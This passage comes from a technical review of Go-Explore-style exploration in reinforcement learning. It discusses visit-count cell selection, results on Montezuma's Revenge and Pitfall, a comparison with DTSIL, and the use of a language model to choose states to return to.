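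This supports the "explore" step on its own, without a resettable simulator, but it does not test whether the agent should favour less-visited places. Yang and colleagues describe a selection rule based on visit counts, but their settings made every known place equally likely to be chosen in four of the environments. In the fifth, a place with one visit was only about 10% more likely to be chosen than a place with 10,000. Most of the agents also took some random actions on the way to their targets, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of returning without exploring along the way.

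Ecoffet and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of two ways to explore in the version with a learned return policy. Each time the agent reached a target, it chose with equal probability between acting at random and using its policy to pursue new targets. In both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the agent eventually discovered about four times as many cells with the policy as with random actions. Early in training there was no difference, because the policy had not yet learned any useful skills. The agent also found about twice as many cells on its way to a target as by acting at random after arriving. Strictly separating returning from exploring is therefore not always necessary, as long as the agent still reaches its target.

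### From fixed rules to language models

DTSIL, which another team developed independently of the 2021 version, also keeps an archive and trains a policy to follow stored routes, but after arriving it explores only with random actions. After the same 3.2 billion frames, Go-Explore with a learned return policy scored about 18,000 points more than DTSIL on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 more on Pitfall, even though its games sometimes repeated the previous action and DTSIL's did not. The two methods differ in several other ways, so the gap does not measure the value of exploring with a policy.

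Ecoffet and colleagues proposed that later versions could learn how to group states into cells and which cells to return to. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a language model to choose where to return. The model may identify a locked door as worth revisiting even if the agent has been there many times, which a visit count cannot show. But if the model never selected a promising cell, that cell would stay unexplored even though the archive still contains the route to it. The original Go-Explore avoids this risk by giving every cell some chance of selection.

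Text also makes returning easy, because a program can restore a partly written solution by copying it. The 2026 tree search with coin-flipping counts, described earlier, also returns to stored partial solutions, though it comes from a different line of research. At test time, its counts affect only where the search continues, as in Go-Explore, and the model receives no reward for choosing an unfamiliar branch.
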